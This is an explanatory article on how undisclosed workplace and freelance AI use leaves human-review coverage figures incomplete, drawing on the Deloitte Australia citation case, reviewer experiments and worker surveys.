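# Undisclosed AI Use at Work and the Measurement of Human Review

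## What a review coverage figure counts and what it leaves out

Review coverage is the share of an organisation's AI-produced work that a person has checked. Organisations track it because generative AI tools can produce fluent text, code and analysis with errors that a quick reading misses, and because the organisation is still responsible for whatever it delivers. Australia's Department of Finance, for instance, tells staff to review all AI outputs and to leave final decisions to people. A coverage figure helps managers see whether staff follow a rule like that. It also interests people concerned with AI oversight more generally, because a falling share of reviewed output, as AI tools take over more of the work, would be a sign that people are losing track of what goes out under their names.

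A review coverage figure can only include AI work that somebody has recorded. Many employees and freelancers use AI without telling their employer or client, so the work they do with it is missing from both the count of AI outputs and the count of reviewed outputs.

### Terms and threshold

A work item is one finished piece of work that someone can count and review, such as a report, a contract draft or a code change. The AI register is the organisation's record of the work items it knows to be AI-produced. Workers' declarations fill it, or approved tools do, or both. Review coverage is then a simple ratio:

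review coverage = reviewed AI-produced items ÷ all AI-produced items

In principle, the denominator of a review coverage figure includes every AI-produced item, but in practice the organisation can count only the items in its register.

For example, a firm might deliver 10,000 work items a quarter and list 1,000 of them in its register as AI-produced. If reviewers have checked 900 of those, the firm reports coverage of 90%. It treats the other 9,000 items as human work. Any AI-produced items among them are hidden items, and the hidden share is their number divided by the number of all AI-produced items, hidden and registered. If there are any hidden items, the true denominator is larger than 1,000 and the 90% describes only the registered items. Colleagues may well have checked some of the hidden items in the ordinary course of business, believing that a person wrote them. The 900 excludes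 this incidental review, even though it is real checking.

A review coverage figure depends on what counts as AI-produced. A work item is AI-produced if an AI tool generated at least half of its substance, meaning the text, code, figures or analysis the recipient wanted, even if a person edited the result. Items that AI only corrected or formatted, or for which it supplied less than half of the substance, do not count.

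The threshold of one half is a convention, and a firm could defend a lower one. Using different thresholds for the register, a staff survey and an inspection of finished work would do more harm than choosing a lower one, because the resulting figures would measure different things.

### One item, from prompt to delivery

Suppose an analyst at the firm uses a chatbot to write a market summary for a client. The analyst pastes in notes, gets four pages back, changes some wording and submits the document to a manager, who sends it to the client. The item could enter the register when the analyst writes the prompt, when the analyst submits the work, or when someone opens the file.

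When an analyst uses the assistant that the firm licenses, the tool's log records the account name, the time and perhaps the prompt, but the firm has no record of the same prompt typed into a personal account on a phone. Ailie Murray, an employment lawyer quoted in Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), pointed to this gap in employers' evidence. In the same article, David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned security teams against assuming that they see the full picture.

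Even a complete log lists conversations rather than work items. An analyst may have asked thirty questions for one summary, or asked one and discarded the answer. Until someone matches conversations to deliverables, the firm can measure usage but doesn't have the denominator for review coverage, which is the number of deliverables made with AI.

The natural time to declare AI use is at submission, usually by ticking a box on a form. The analyst may leave the box blank, but the rules may also exempt the item, which is easier to overlook. At the Department of Finance, staff need not disclose AI use for routine drafting or summarising if a staff member has reviewed and approved the final content. Low-risk internal content is also exempt, as are marked drafts that will still undergo substantive editing. Staff must disclose AI use when no subject matter expert has reviewed the content, among other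 cases. These rules are a reasonable way to decide what readers need to know, but a firm that filled its register from such disclosures would miss many reviewed items and keep the unreviewed ones, so its coverage figure could be too low.

Some registers list use cases, which are types of task such as summarising public submissions, rather than individual work items. Staff at DAFF, Australia's agriculture department, must report their use of AI to a division that manages an internal use case register, and the Department of Finance also keeps a use case register. One entry may cover three documents or three thousand, so nobody can calculate review coverage from it.

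The last chance to identify AI use is a label on the file, either a sentence in the document or a tag in its properties. When an analyst copies text from a chat window into a blank document, there is normally no label, and someone has to add one by hand. A label may also accurately describe one use of AI but omit another.

### Undisclosed use and unapproved use

AI use is undisclosed when the employer or client who receives the work does not know about it, whether or not the employer allows the tool. Unapproved use, often called shadow AI, is the use of a tool that the employer has not authorized. Either can occur without the other, but people often conflate them in public discussion.

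| | Approved tool | Unapproved tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed** | An analyst drafts a summary in the firm's licensed assistant and ticks the AI box on submission. | A programmer writes a code change with a banned chatbot and says so in the note to the team lead. |
| **Undisclosed** | An analyst drafts the same summary in the licensed assistant and leaves the box blank. | A clerk writes a letter to a customer with a personal chatbot account on a phone and tells nobody. |

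Whether an item reaches the register depends mostly on disclosure. The programmer's code change can be entered if the firm lets people record a breach of the rules. The analyst's undeclared summary is entered only if someone matches the tool's log to the finished document. Whether a tool is approved matters more to security staff, who worry about confidential data leaving the organisation, and to whoever enforces the rules. Claims Journal reported that Gloucestershire Police dismissed a staff member who had used AI against the force's rules and got around blocked sites with personal accounts. A statistic on banned tools covers only the right-hand column of the table, so it can't be used as a measure of the undisclosed share.

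Who lacks the information also matters. A worker may hide AI use from an employer, which leaves the firm's own register incomplete. A firm may also know about all its AI use but not tell a client, in which case the firm's register is complete and the client's is empty. Freelancers have no employer, so the only question is whether they tell their clients.

AI use often goes undisclosed because nobody asked about it, not because anyone hid it. The law firm Mallesons has warned Australian government agencies that where a contract does not prevent AI use, suppliers may already be using it without the agency's knowledge. The same can happen inside firms. Half of the AI users in the UK survey that Claims Journal covered had received no formal guidance or training. Not asking keeps an item out of the register just as concealment does, but it is much easier to fix, because the firm can add a question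 to the form.

### Deloitte Australia's 2025 report

Freedom-of-information releases make it unusually easy to follow one case in which a client learned late about AI use. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and IT system that check whether people on income support meet their obligations. CFO Dive put the contract's original value at about A$440,000.

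In a letter to the Department of Finance dated 2 September 2025, Deloitte (2025) explained that its client, the employment department, had agreed to the use of a ChatGPT-based tool chain, hosted on the department's own cloud account, to analyse the system's code. Towards the end of the project, the Deloitte team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house assistant, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. The agreement covered neither task.

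The client's staff looked at the footnotes before delivery. On 1 July an assistant director sent Deloitte a list of twelve faults under the heading of formatting, in an email that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released. Nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July.

On 22 August a journalist at the Australian Financial Review asked the department about two books that the report cited and attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that they do not exist. A further query on 27 August concerned a quotation that the report attributed to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judge's order, which has no such paragraphs. Fortune (2025) credited a researcher named Rudge with discovering the errors, whom HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* identifies as Christopher Rudge of the University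 of Sydney.

Department staff then checked the references one at a time and marked each as accurate or in need of review. They found more works they could not trace, and an article whose authors' names Deloitte had scrambled. The draft of 1 July may not yet have contained every invented source, so the two checks cannot be compared exactly. Still, incidental review has a general weakness, which is that a dead link looks like a typing error to a reader who has no reason to doubt that the source exists.

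Deloitte and the employment department also disputed what the department had known and when. In a letter of 2 September, Deloitte assured the department that it had told it the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, replied on 8 September that Deloitte had "at no point" attributed them to generative AI. In that reply, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) has also released, Rishniw noted Deloitte's acknowledgement that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI, and asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. According to HCAMag, Deloitte withdrew the assurance on 12 September.

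Deloitte's corrected *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), dated 26 September, went online on 3 October. The update notice at the front lists repairs to the citations and the court summary but doesn't mention AI. The methodology sections disclose AI use, but HCAMag found that they name only the agreed tool chain. Anyone compiling a register from file labels would have recorded the code analysis and missed the citation work, where the problems were.

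Deloitte repaid the instalment. On 14 October its Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, wrote to the department to apologise and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). By December the government was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The department replaced the report again, with further corrections, in February 2026.

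Gorton's apology seems at odds with the September letter, in which Deloitte maintained that staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but not all. The two can both be true if the review was poor. A coverage figure counts a poor review the same as a careful one.

A court summary and a set of citations make up far less than half of a long report, so those two tasks alone would not put the report over the threshold for an AI-produced item. If Deloitte had counted the reference list as a separate work item, the list might have qualified. A firm that delivers large documents has to decide how large a work item is before its coverage figure means much, and even then a small AI-written part can cause most of the harm.

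The Department of Finance has since issued contract templates that require agencies to either consent to AI use or prohibit it. If an agency consents, the supplier must say which AI systems it will use and how much, check their outputs and keep detailed records. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, a 2025 government plan also requires suppliers on two consulting panels to declare planned AI use when they quote. That declaration would probably have missed Deloitte's citation work, which the team took up just before delivery. The record-keeping requirement would be more likely to catch such work.

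### Why the known cases involve visible errors

Outsiders uncovered the Australian errors because it is easy to check whether a cited book exists. Other public cases have come to light in the same way. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian provincial government that cited fake studies under real researchers' names.

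Disclosure does not prevent such errors. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an A$166,000 study of university mergers for Western Australia in which Deloitte stated that it had used AI to gather research, summarise and proofread. The study still contained invented references, which critics began to flag in a Reddit post. Guardian Australia later found wrong sums in an appendix, including two costs that add up to A$659 million but were printed with a total of A$399 million. Listing the study correctly in an AI register would not have corrected these errors.

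When an analyst generates a competent market summary with AI and never discloses it, nobody complains and no journalist writes about it, because the summary contains no error that a stranger could easily check, such as a fake book. The public cases therefore cannot show how common hidden AI work is, and they probably make its quality look worse than it usually is.

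## How unlogged AI work changes the coverage figure

The firm in the running example reports coverage of 90% because reviewers have checked 900 of its 1,000 registered items. True coverage also depends on the number of hidden items and how many of them somebody checked anyway.

### The formula and its bounds

Let L be the number of registered items and R the number of those that someone has reviewed. Let H be the number of hidden items and v the share of them that received incidental review. Then:

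reported coverage = R ÷ L

true coverage = (R + vH) ÷ (L + H)

The firm can read L and R off its register. It has to estimate H, and it rarely has any record of v. But v cannot be lower than 0 or higher than 1, so for any given H the true coverage lies between two bounds:

lower bound (v = 0) = R ÷ (L + H)

upper bound (v = 1) = (R + H) ÷ (L + H)

Suppose the firm has 600 hidden items, which makes 1,600 AI-produced items in all. The firm reports 90% coverage however many of the hidden items were checked, but true coverage depends on that number. If nobody checked any, true coverage is 900 ÷ 1,600, or 56%. If colleagues happened to check half, it is 1,200 ÷ 1,600, or 75%. If they checked all 600, it is 1,500 ÷ 1,600, or 94%.

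The distance between the bounds is H ÷ (L + H), which is the hidden share. Here the hidden share is 37.5%, so the bounds are 37.5 percentage points apart. A firm that knows nothing about incidental review can therefore use an estimate of the hidden share to measure how uncertain its coverage is.

True coverage is an average of two review rates, R ÷ L for registered items and v for hidden ones, weighted by the number of items in each group. Subtracting the reported figure from that average gives:

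true coverage − reported coverage = hidden share × (v − R ÷ L)

So if there are any hidden items, the two figures agree only when v = R ÷ L. In the example, colleagues would have to check 540 of the 600 hidden items. The reported figure is too high if they check fewer and too low if they check more.

The coverage figure can be too low where the rules exempt reviewed work from disclosure, as the Department of Finance's rules do for routine drafts, because all of the exempt work has been reviewed (v = 1). Without such an exemption, a review rate of 90% for unlogged work would be surprising unless a manager reads everything before it goes out.

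### How the result moves with the number of hidden items

The table keeps L at 1,000 and R at 900, so the firm reports 90% in every row.

| Hidden items (H) | Hidden share | True coverage if nobody checked them (v = 0) | If colleagues checked half (v = 0.5) | If colleagues checked all (v = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 9% | 82% | 86% | 91% |
| 300 | 23% | 69% | 81% | 92% |
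| 600 | 37.5% | 56% | 75% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 45% | 70% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 67% | 30% | 63% | 97% |
| 9,000 | 90% | 9% | 54% | 99% |

The last row shows the extreme case, in which AI produced everything the firm delivered. A firm that reports 90% coverage can understate its true coverage by at most 10 points but can overstate it by far more.

The first few hidden items lower true coverage the most. If nobody checks them, the first 100 lower it by 8 points, while another 100 on top of 1,000 lower it by only about 2. A firm can also calculate how many unchecked hidden items would bring coverage down to a level t, using R ÷ t − L. For a level of 80%, that is 125 items, or 1.4% of the 9,000 that the firm treats as human work. For 50%, it is 800.

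Auditing the register does not help with this, because an auditor who confirms that reviewers checked all 900 items has confirmed R but learned nothing about H.

### What an incidental reviewer checks

In the formulas, v is a simple count, but people may check an item differently when they think a colleague wrote it. Much of the evidence comes from programming, where review before release is routine. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners matching questions about code changes written by people and those written mainly by AI. To verify difficult logic in a person's code, 52.6% would trust the author's reasoning. Only 15.0% would trust AI output because it passed its tests.

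More of the practitioners also ran or inspected tests for AI changes than for human changes (65.0% against 52.1%), and more rewrote part of the logic themselves (20.5% against 11.1%). If they ran out of time to verify one part of a change, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

Someone who reviews a code change without knowing that AI wrote it would presumably treat it as human work and rely on the author's track record. In the survey, 77.9% of practitioners named track record as a reason to trust a human change, but it is weak evidence about code the author did not write. Reviewers also ask human authors for clarification more often, and an author who cannot explain the code may reveal that AI wrote it. These habits are self-reported, not observed. The two options about trust also differed in wording, which may account for some of the gap between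 them.

An invented source is an obvious example of what a reviewer of written work might miss, because human colleagues seldom invent one. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated citations that GPTZero, an AI detection company, found in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They appeared in 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted, and three to five expert reviewers had assessed each paper. Reviewers' failure rate can't be calculated from these figures, because reviewers may have rejected other papers with the same fault. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), which found such references in papers at language-processing conferences, notes that rejected papers are generally not public and suggests that busy reviewers may not always verify citations.

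People can use a hidden item without reviewing it. In the US insurance case Lacey v. State Farm, a lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to generate an outline for a brief and sent it to lawyers at a second firm, K&L Gates, who worked it into the text. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the research before filing, according to a 2025 order from the federal court for the Central District of California. *Sanctions for Undisclosed AI Use Underscore Risks of Generative Tools in Litigation* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that the K&L Gates lawyers did not know AI had produced the outline, and that nine of the brief's 27 citations were flawed. A firm that counted every hidden item used in this way as reviewed would set v far too high.

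Reviewers are also unlikely to realise their mistake just by reading. Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, gave eight urologists 60 abstracts of urology studies, 45 of them written by AI. The urologists recognised the AI-written abstracts 49.3% of the time, and confident urologists were no more accurate than the others. Unlike incidental reviewers, the urologists were looking for AI.

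### Experiments on whether knowing makes a difference

Researchers can test how knowing about AI use affects people's judgment by showing them identical work under different labels. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people in the United States rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. The half of the comments that contained a logical fallacy scored 3.35 on average when labeled as human-written and 2.53 when labeled as AI-written. Sound comments scored about the same under every label. Participants who believed that a human had written the comments, with or without AI help, spent about 25 minutes on the task, compared with 28 minutes for the others.

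Flawed comments with no label scored 2.40, about as low as those labelled as AI. Readers seem to have become lenient because they believed a human had written the comments, not merely because nobody had mentioned AI. A colleague's name on a document probably creates the same belief at work. But the participants were members of the public reading comments, with no responsibility for the result.

The evidence on programmers is mixed. In a 2024 laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, summarised in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), 28 developers searched and verified more, and repaired code better, when they knew that a machine had generated it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code that sometimes carried an AI label. The label made them look about a third longer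 at one six-line passage and 60% longer at a more complex one of 25 lines. Their eyes moved over the code in equally small steps with and without the label, which the researchers took to mean that the review was no more thorough. The study did not measure how many faults the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time improved their reviews.

Two larger experiments found no effect from AI labels or disclosure. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code revision. Labeling the revision as human or AI made no statistically supported difference to their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft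 engineers review four pieces of code each. Telling them that the author had used AI had no detectable effect on their ratings or on how many comments they left.

Almost all of those engineers (97.8%) used AI to generate code themselves, so they may have suspected AI in everything they read. Some may also have overlooked the disclosure, a short message beside the code. In a workplace like theirs, an undeclared item may well get much the same review as a declared one. However, the engineers rated identical code more highly when its author had a senior title, so a senior colleague's hidden AI work might be reviewed less strictly than a junior's.

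Knowing that AI was used can even make a review worse. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. When the work deserved an 8, teachers who believed AI had given the 5 chose marks 22% further from the fair one than teachers who believed a colleague had given it. When the work deserved a 2, the supposed source of the mark made no clear difference. The teachers seem to have taken a harsh mark from AI as a sign of competence.

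None of these experiments tested professionals reviewing a hidden item as part of their job. They give firms good reason to doubt that incidental review is always as good as informed review, but they don't show how much to discount v.

### Whether incidental review should count

The argument for counting checks of unlogged AI work is that coverage measures whether a person has checked the work. A manager who reads a market summary and corrects a wrong growth rate has checked it, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The experiments at Microsoft and by Singh and colleagues support this view, at least for code. Under this view, if colleagues checked 300 of the 600 hidden items, all 300 count and coverage is 75%.

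The argument against counting the 300 checks is that organisations require review of AI output partly because AI makes errors that readers of human work do not expect. A reviewer who thinks an item is a colleague's work has no reason to follow the steps the firm designed for AI output, such as looking up every source. Without the 300 checks, coverage would be 56%.

The stricter answer is easier to apply because it requires an estimate of H but not of v. It also limits how high coverage can go. If reviewers checked the remaining 100 registered items, the firm would report 100%, but coverage on the strict count would be only 1,000 ÷ 1,600, or 62.5%. To raise it further, the firm would have to get hidden items into the register and then review them.

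Whichever answer a firm prefers, it should hold registered and hidden items to the same standard. If a quick read and a signature are enough to put a registered item among the 900, it makes little sense to reject a manager's careful reading of a hidden one. If the standard is that someone traced the sources and recalculated the figures, then some incidental reviews will meet it and some of the 900 may not. Let q be the share of incidental reviews that meet the standard, and let R include only the registered reviews that meet it. Then:

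coverage to a common standard = (R + qvH) ÷ (L + H)

Suppose all 900 registered reviews qualify, along with 40% of the 300 incidental ones. Coverage is then (900 + 120) ÷ 1,600, or about 64%. The 40% is illustrative, and a firm would have to estimate its own percentage by re-examining a sample of items.

### Why error rates do not carry over to hidden items

Reviewers' records also show how often they find errors, but that rate may not apply to hidden work. Suppose reviewers found a serious error in 36 of the 900 registered items they checked, or 4%. A manager who applied that rate to the 600 hidden items would expect 24 of them to have serious errors.

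That estimate is sound only if hidden items are faulty as often as registered ones and reviewers notice the same proportion of faults in both. Neither assumption is safe, because workers do not choose at random what to declare, and hidden items may involve different tasks, tools and amounts of care. Hidden items could be faulty less often, for example if people tend not to bother declaring short, routine pieces, or more often, if people use weaker tools in secret.

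Comparing error rates after incidental review does not settle the matter, as an invented case shows:

| | Registered items | Hidden items |
|---|---|---|
| Items that someone checked | 900 | 300 |
| Items that really contain a serious error | 45 (5%) | 30 (10%) |
| Share of those errors that reviewers notice | 80% | 40% |
| Errors found | 36 | 12 |
| Errors found per item checked | 4% | 4% |

The firm's records show the same 4% fault rate for both groups, although hidden items are faulty twice as often. If the other 300 hidden items are no better, there are 60 faulty hidden items, not the 24 that a 4% rate implies. Reviewers have caught 12 of the 60, and the other 48 go to clients.

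The error rate among registered items is a fair guide to the rate among undeclared ones only where the two groups are alike in whatever affects errors. A firm might get a closer estimate by comparing similar items, such as market summaries from the same licensed assistant, some declared and some found later in its logs. It should still have the same reviewers check both sets to the same standard, because ordinary checking may have missed more errors in the undeclared set.

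### How declaring less raises reported coverage

In the running example, 100 of the 1,000 registered items have not been reviewed. Suppose the work is the same next quarter, but staff stop declaring those 100 items. The register then holds 900 items, all reviewed, and reported coverage rises from 90% to 100%.

Nobody has checked any more items. The 100 items have moved from the register to the hidden group, which grows from 600 to 700, and the total number of AI-produced items is still 1,600. True coverage therefore stays at 56% if nobody checked the hidden items, or 75% if colleagues checked 300 of them. The firm has also lost its list of the 100 items it knew it still had to review.

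When coverage is high, leaving an unreviewed item out of the register raises reported coverage almost as much as reviewing it. If R of the L items in the register have been reviewed, one more review raises coverage by 1 ÷ L, while removing one unreviewed item raises it by R ÷ (L × (L − 1)). For a large register, the second increase is about R ÷ L times the first. At 90% coverage, omitting an item therefore raises the figure about nine-tenths as much as reviewing it, and takes no work. With 1,000 items in the register, the firm could go from 90% to 95% by reviewing 50 more items or by leaving out 53 unreviewed ones.

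Fuller disclosure can also lower the coverage figure. If the firm persuaded staff to declare all 600 hidden items and had no record that anyone had reviewed them, reported coverage would fall from 90% to 56%, even though the firm's oversight would have improved. Anyone comparing quarters needs to see L as well as the percentage. A jump in coverage is a warning sign if the register has shrunk while staff are using AI as much as before.

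A coverage target gives staff a reason to leave AI work undeclared when managers judge them by the figure, staff also decide what enters the register, and omitting an item is less burdensome for them than getting it reviewed, even allowing for the risk of discovery. A team that fills in its own declarations and waits a week for each review is in this position. Staff have much less room to leave things out when they use an approved tool that registers items automatically.

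The chance of being found out is often small. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that nobody can enforce a duty to disclose AI use without a way to verify the disclosure, and that no reliable method exists for telling AI text from human text afterwards. It also describes how overloaded reviewers keep approving items with little or no examination. A target can therefore inflate R with nominal reviews while shrinking L.

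Any of this can happen even when staff are honest. With the threshold at one half, an analyst who has rewritten much of a draft may be unsure whether AI's share is 45% or 55%. If declaring the item means a week's delay and a worse figure for the team, the analyst has a reason to settle on 45%.

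## What surveys find about hidden AI use at work

A firm that wants to know how many hidden items it has will usually turn first to published surveys, because they are free to read. The reported share of workers who conceal AI use ranges from under a third to over half. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions and in who answered them. To use a figure, a firm therefore needs to know its base, which is the group of people it is a percentage of.

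### How many workers conceal AI use

The largest academic study is the University of Melbourne's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The university, KPMG Australia and KPMG International paid for the study, and the university's researchers ran it independently. More than 32,000 respondents were in work. The researchers call this whole group employees, although some were business owners or freelancers.

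The researchers gave employees who use AI a list of behaviours and asked, "At your work, how often have you…", with answers from never to very often. Two of the behaviours concern concealment:

| Behaviour | Never | Rarely | Sometimes to very often | Ever (rarely or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided revealing AI use | 39% | 19% | 42% | 61% |
| Presented AI-generated content as one's own | 45% | 16% | 39% | 55% |

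The study's headline figure for "non-transparent" use, 57%, is roughly the average of the two answers, so it doesn't describe any particular group of people. It can't be the share who had done at least one of the two things, because that share must be at least 61%. The 61% figure is more useful for review coverage, because the register depends largely on disclosure.

The 61% includes anyone who has avoided revealing AI use even once, and nearly a third of that group had done so only rarely. The 42% who did it at least sometimes are a better guide to habitual concealment. The researchers also didn't specify whom people had hidden their AI use from. An employee who hid it from a colleague but disclosed it on the submission form would still count toward the 61%.

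All these percentages refer to AI users, who made up 73% of employees in the study. The other 27% never intentionally used AI at work. About 45% of all employees (0.61 × 0.73) had therefore avoided revealing AI use at least once, and about 31% had done so at least sometimes. Press coverage of the study includes a headline claiming that over half of workers hide their AI use from their bosses, which applies the percentage for AI users to all workers.

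The global average may also be wrong for a firm's own country. Each country supplied about 1,000 respondents, so Estonia counts for as much as India. In advanced economies, 35% of employees never used AI at work, compared with 15% in emerging ones. If 61% of users in advanced economies had avoided revealing their use, they would make up about 40% of all employees there. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers found that frequent users were more likely to use AI in complacent or inappropriate ways, and advanced economies have fewer frequent users.

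The largest UK sample is in the Deloitte survey that Claims Journal covered. Deloitte, which advises companies on AI, questioned 25,000 workers between 7 May and 10 June 2026, according to Telecompaper's *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers*. Woollacott's *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* (2026) reported that 63% had used generative AI for work and 31% were using it without their employer's knowledge.

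Press accounts differ on what the 31% is a percentage of. TechRadar's *I’ve just done about 2 weeks' work in an hour* describes it as nearly a third of generative AI users, which would be about 20% of all workers. Telecompaper's account can be read as a third of all workers, which would be about half of users. TechRadar is more explicit, so 20% of all workers is the better reading.

Another Deloitte survey, part of its 2026 Human Capital Trends research, found that 44% of UK workers had used AI to automate part of their job, "often without their employer's knowledge". The 44% covers everyone who had automated something, whether or not their employer knew, and "often" could mean almost any share of them, so the figure doesn't show how common hidden use is.

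WalkMe's *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026) reports a US survey on a more specific kind of concealment, passing off AI-generated work as one's own. Between 10 and 20 June 2026, the polling firm Propeller Insights questioned 2,037 adults who use AI in their jobs, and 32.5% said they had done this. WalkMe, a software company owned by SAP, sells software that guides staff through their applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that workers need help with AI.

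That is far below the 55% of AI users in the Melbourne study who had presented AI-generated content as their own. The two descriptions sound alike, but "passing off" implies deceit, and some people who do not mention their AI use may not think the phrase describes them. The year before, WalkMe (2025) commissioned a survey of 1,000 American AI users, 49% of whom said that, to avoid judgement, they had claimed not to use AI. The share who had just not mentioned it was probably higher, because a denial goes further than silence.

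HRreview's *UK workers ‘hide AI use and fear its social implications’* reports a smaller figure from a poll, in which one third of workers avoided disclosing AI use to senior staff. Unlike the Melbourne question, this one covers only disclosure to senior staff, and a worker can avoid telling them while being open with a team leader who keeps the register.

### Unapproved tools and rule-breaking

The highest percentages in this field are often for the use of unapproved tools, which workers may use openly. In October 2025 the research company Censuswide surveyed 2,003 UK employees for Microsoft, which sells AI assistants to employers. According to Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, 71% had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work and 51% did so every week.

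Some employees (28%) said they used such tools because their company offered no approved option. Their managers may know about this use and welcome it. The 71% also covers different kinds of work. Respondents used consumer assistants to draft and answer workplace messages (49%), to draft materials such as reports and presentations (40%) and for finance-related tasks (22%). A drafted report might count as an AI-produced work item, but many of the messages would not be work items.

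Microsoft's figure is hard to reconcile with Deloitte's. Deloitte found that 63% of UK workers had ever used generative AI for work, approved or not, and it ran its survey more than six months after Microsoft's. The share using unapproved tools cannot be larger than the share using any tools, so the two companies must have surveyed different kinds of workers or defined AI use differently. Microsoft's sample included at least 500 people from large businesses and 500 from the public sector. Deloitte's sample is twelve times as large, which reduces random error, but it could still over-represent some kinds of worker.

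TechRound reports that the recruitment consultancy SThree surveyed more than 5,000 professionals in several countries and found that 50% of the UK tech workers among them used unapproved AI tools every week. This adds to the doubt, because Microsoft found almost exactly the same share among UK employees in general, and one would expect it to be much higher among tech workers. Either Microsoft's panel contained unusually keen AI users, or tech workers have better approved tools and so less reason to use others.

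Survey estimates of banned AI use differ even more widely. Claims Journal reported that almost one in ten UK workers in Deloitte's survey had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of, though a heading in the same article puts the share using "unsanctioned" tools at nearly a quarter. Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, reported that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned tools. That share should be smaller than the share who use banned tools at all, because it counts only those who hide their use, yet it is about seven times Deloitte's figure. Office workers' greater use of AI is unlikely to explain the gap by itself.

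The Melbourne study allows a comparison between workplaces with different rules. Gillespie and colleagues asked AI users whether they had contravened policies or guidelines, or had uploaded company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools. Such behaviour was most common where employers had banned generative AI:

| What the employee reported about the employer's rules | Share who broke rules or uploaded sensitive material |
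|---|---|
| A ban on generative AI | 67% |
| A policy guiding its use | 56% |
| Unsure whether there was a policy | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

The researchers reasonably suggest that outright bans may be ineffective, but the table does not show that bans lead to rule-breaking. Employees whose workplace has no AI policy have none to break, which lowers the bottom figure by definition. Employers may have introduced rules because their staff were already using AI heavily or had caused an incident. Only 6% of employees reported a ban, so the 67% comes from a small and perhaps unusual group.

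The comparison does make it unsafe for a firm to record zero hidden items just because it has banned AI. Employees who declare that they used a banned tool are admitting that they broke the rules, so a register that relies on declarations will probably contain few such entries. Firms without bans have a different problem, since 56% of AI users in the Melbourne study had used AI tools at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

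### What freelancers tell their clients

Clients depend even more on what workers tell them, since they don't control a freelancer's computer or see any tool logs. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, studied disclosure from both sides. The researchers, from the University of Southern California, Emory University and IBM Research, recruited people through freelance platforms in several stages:

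| Stage | Participants | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 41 freelancers | Described how they used AI and what they told clients |
| Worker survey | 100 freelancers | Answered questions based on the interviews |
| Client survey | 145 clients | Answered matching questions and supplied their AI policies |
| Policy survey | 100 new freelancers | Interpreted policies from the client survey and said how they would act |

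Nearly 79% of the freelancers used AI in their work. The researchers identified five disclosure practices from the interviews. Three of the 41 interviewees (7%) never disclosed AI use, and 16 (39%) disclosed it only if a client asked. Eight (20%) decided case by case, for example telling clients about AI on a sensitive project but not on a routine transcription. Nine (22%) disclosed it with reassurance, such as that AI had only helped with brainstorming and that they had checked the result. The remaining five (12%) disclosed it from the start in proposals, contracts or notes attached to the work.

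The most common practice among the freelancers is to wait until someone asks about their AI use, which is neither concealment nor disclosure in the usual sense. Those who wait would answer truthfully, though often in general terms, and could honestly deny in a survey that they hide anything.

In the surveys, clients expected more disclosure of AI use than freelancers offered. Of the clients, 25.9% expected freelancers to disclose it proactively, while 8.6% of freelancers said they would. A larger share of freelancers (53.8%) than clients (40.7%) thought disclosure unnecessary. The difference in attitudes was statistically significant, but the 8.6% is fewer than ten people, so the true share could easily be half that or nearly double it.

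Part of the gap seems to come from freelancers overestimating how well clients can detect AI use. Among freelancers, 63.5% believed that clients could recognise it most of the time just by looking at the work, and one interviewee took a client's silence as consent. Clients rated their own ability to recognise it at only 3.11 on a five-point scale, and the platforms gave them no detection tools. When neither side mentions AI, the freelancer may therefore believe that the client already knows, while the client may assume that a person did the work.

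Freelancers may also have hidden AI use from clients who would have accepted it. While 78% of clients said they would permit AI, 66% of freelancers believed they were allowed to use it. The samples were small enough that this difference could be due to chance.

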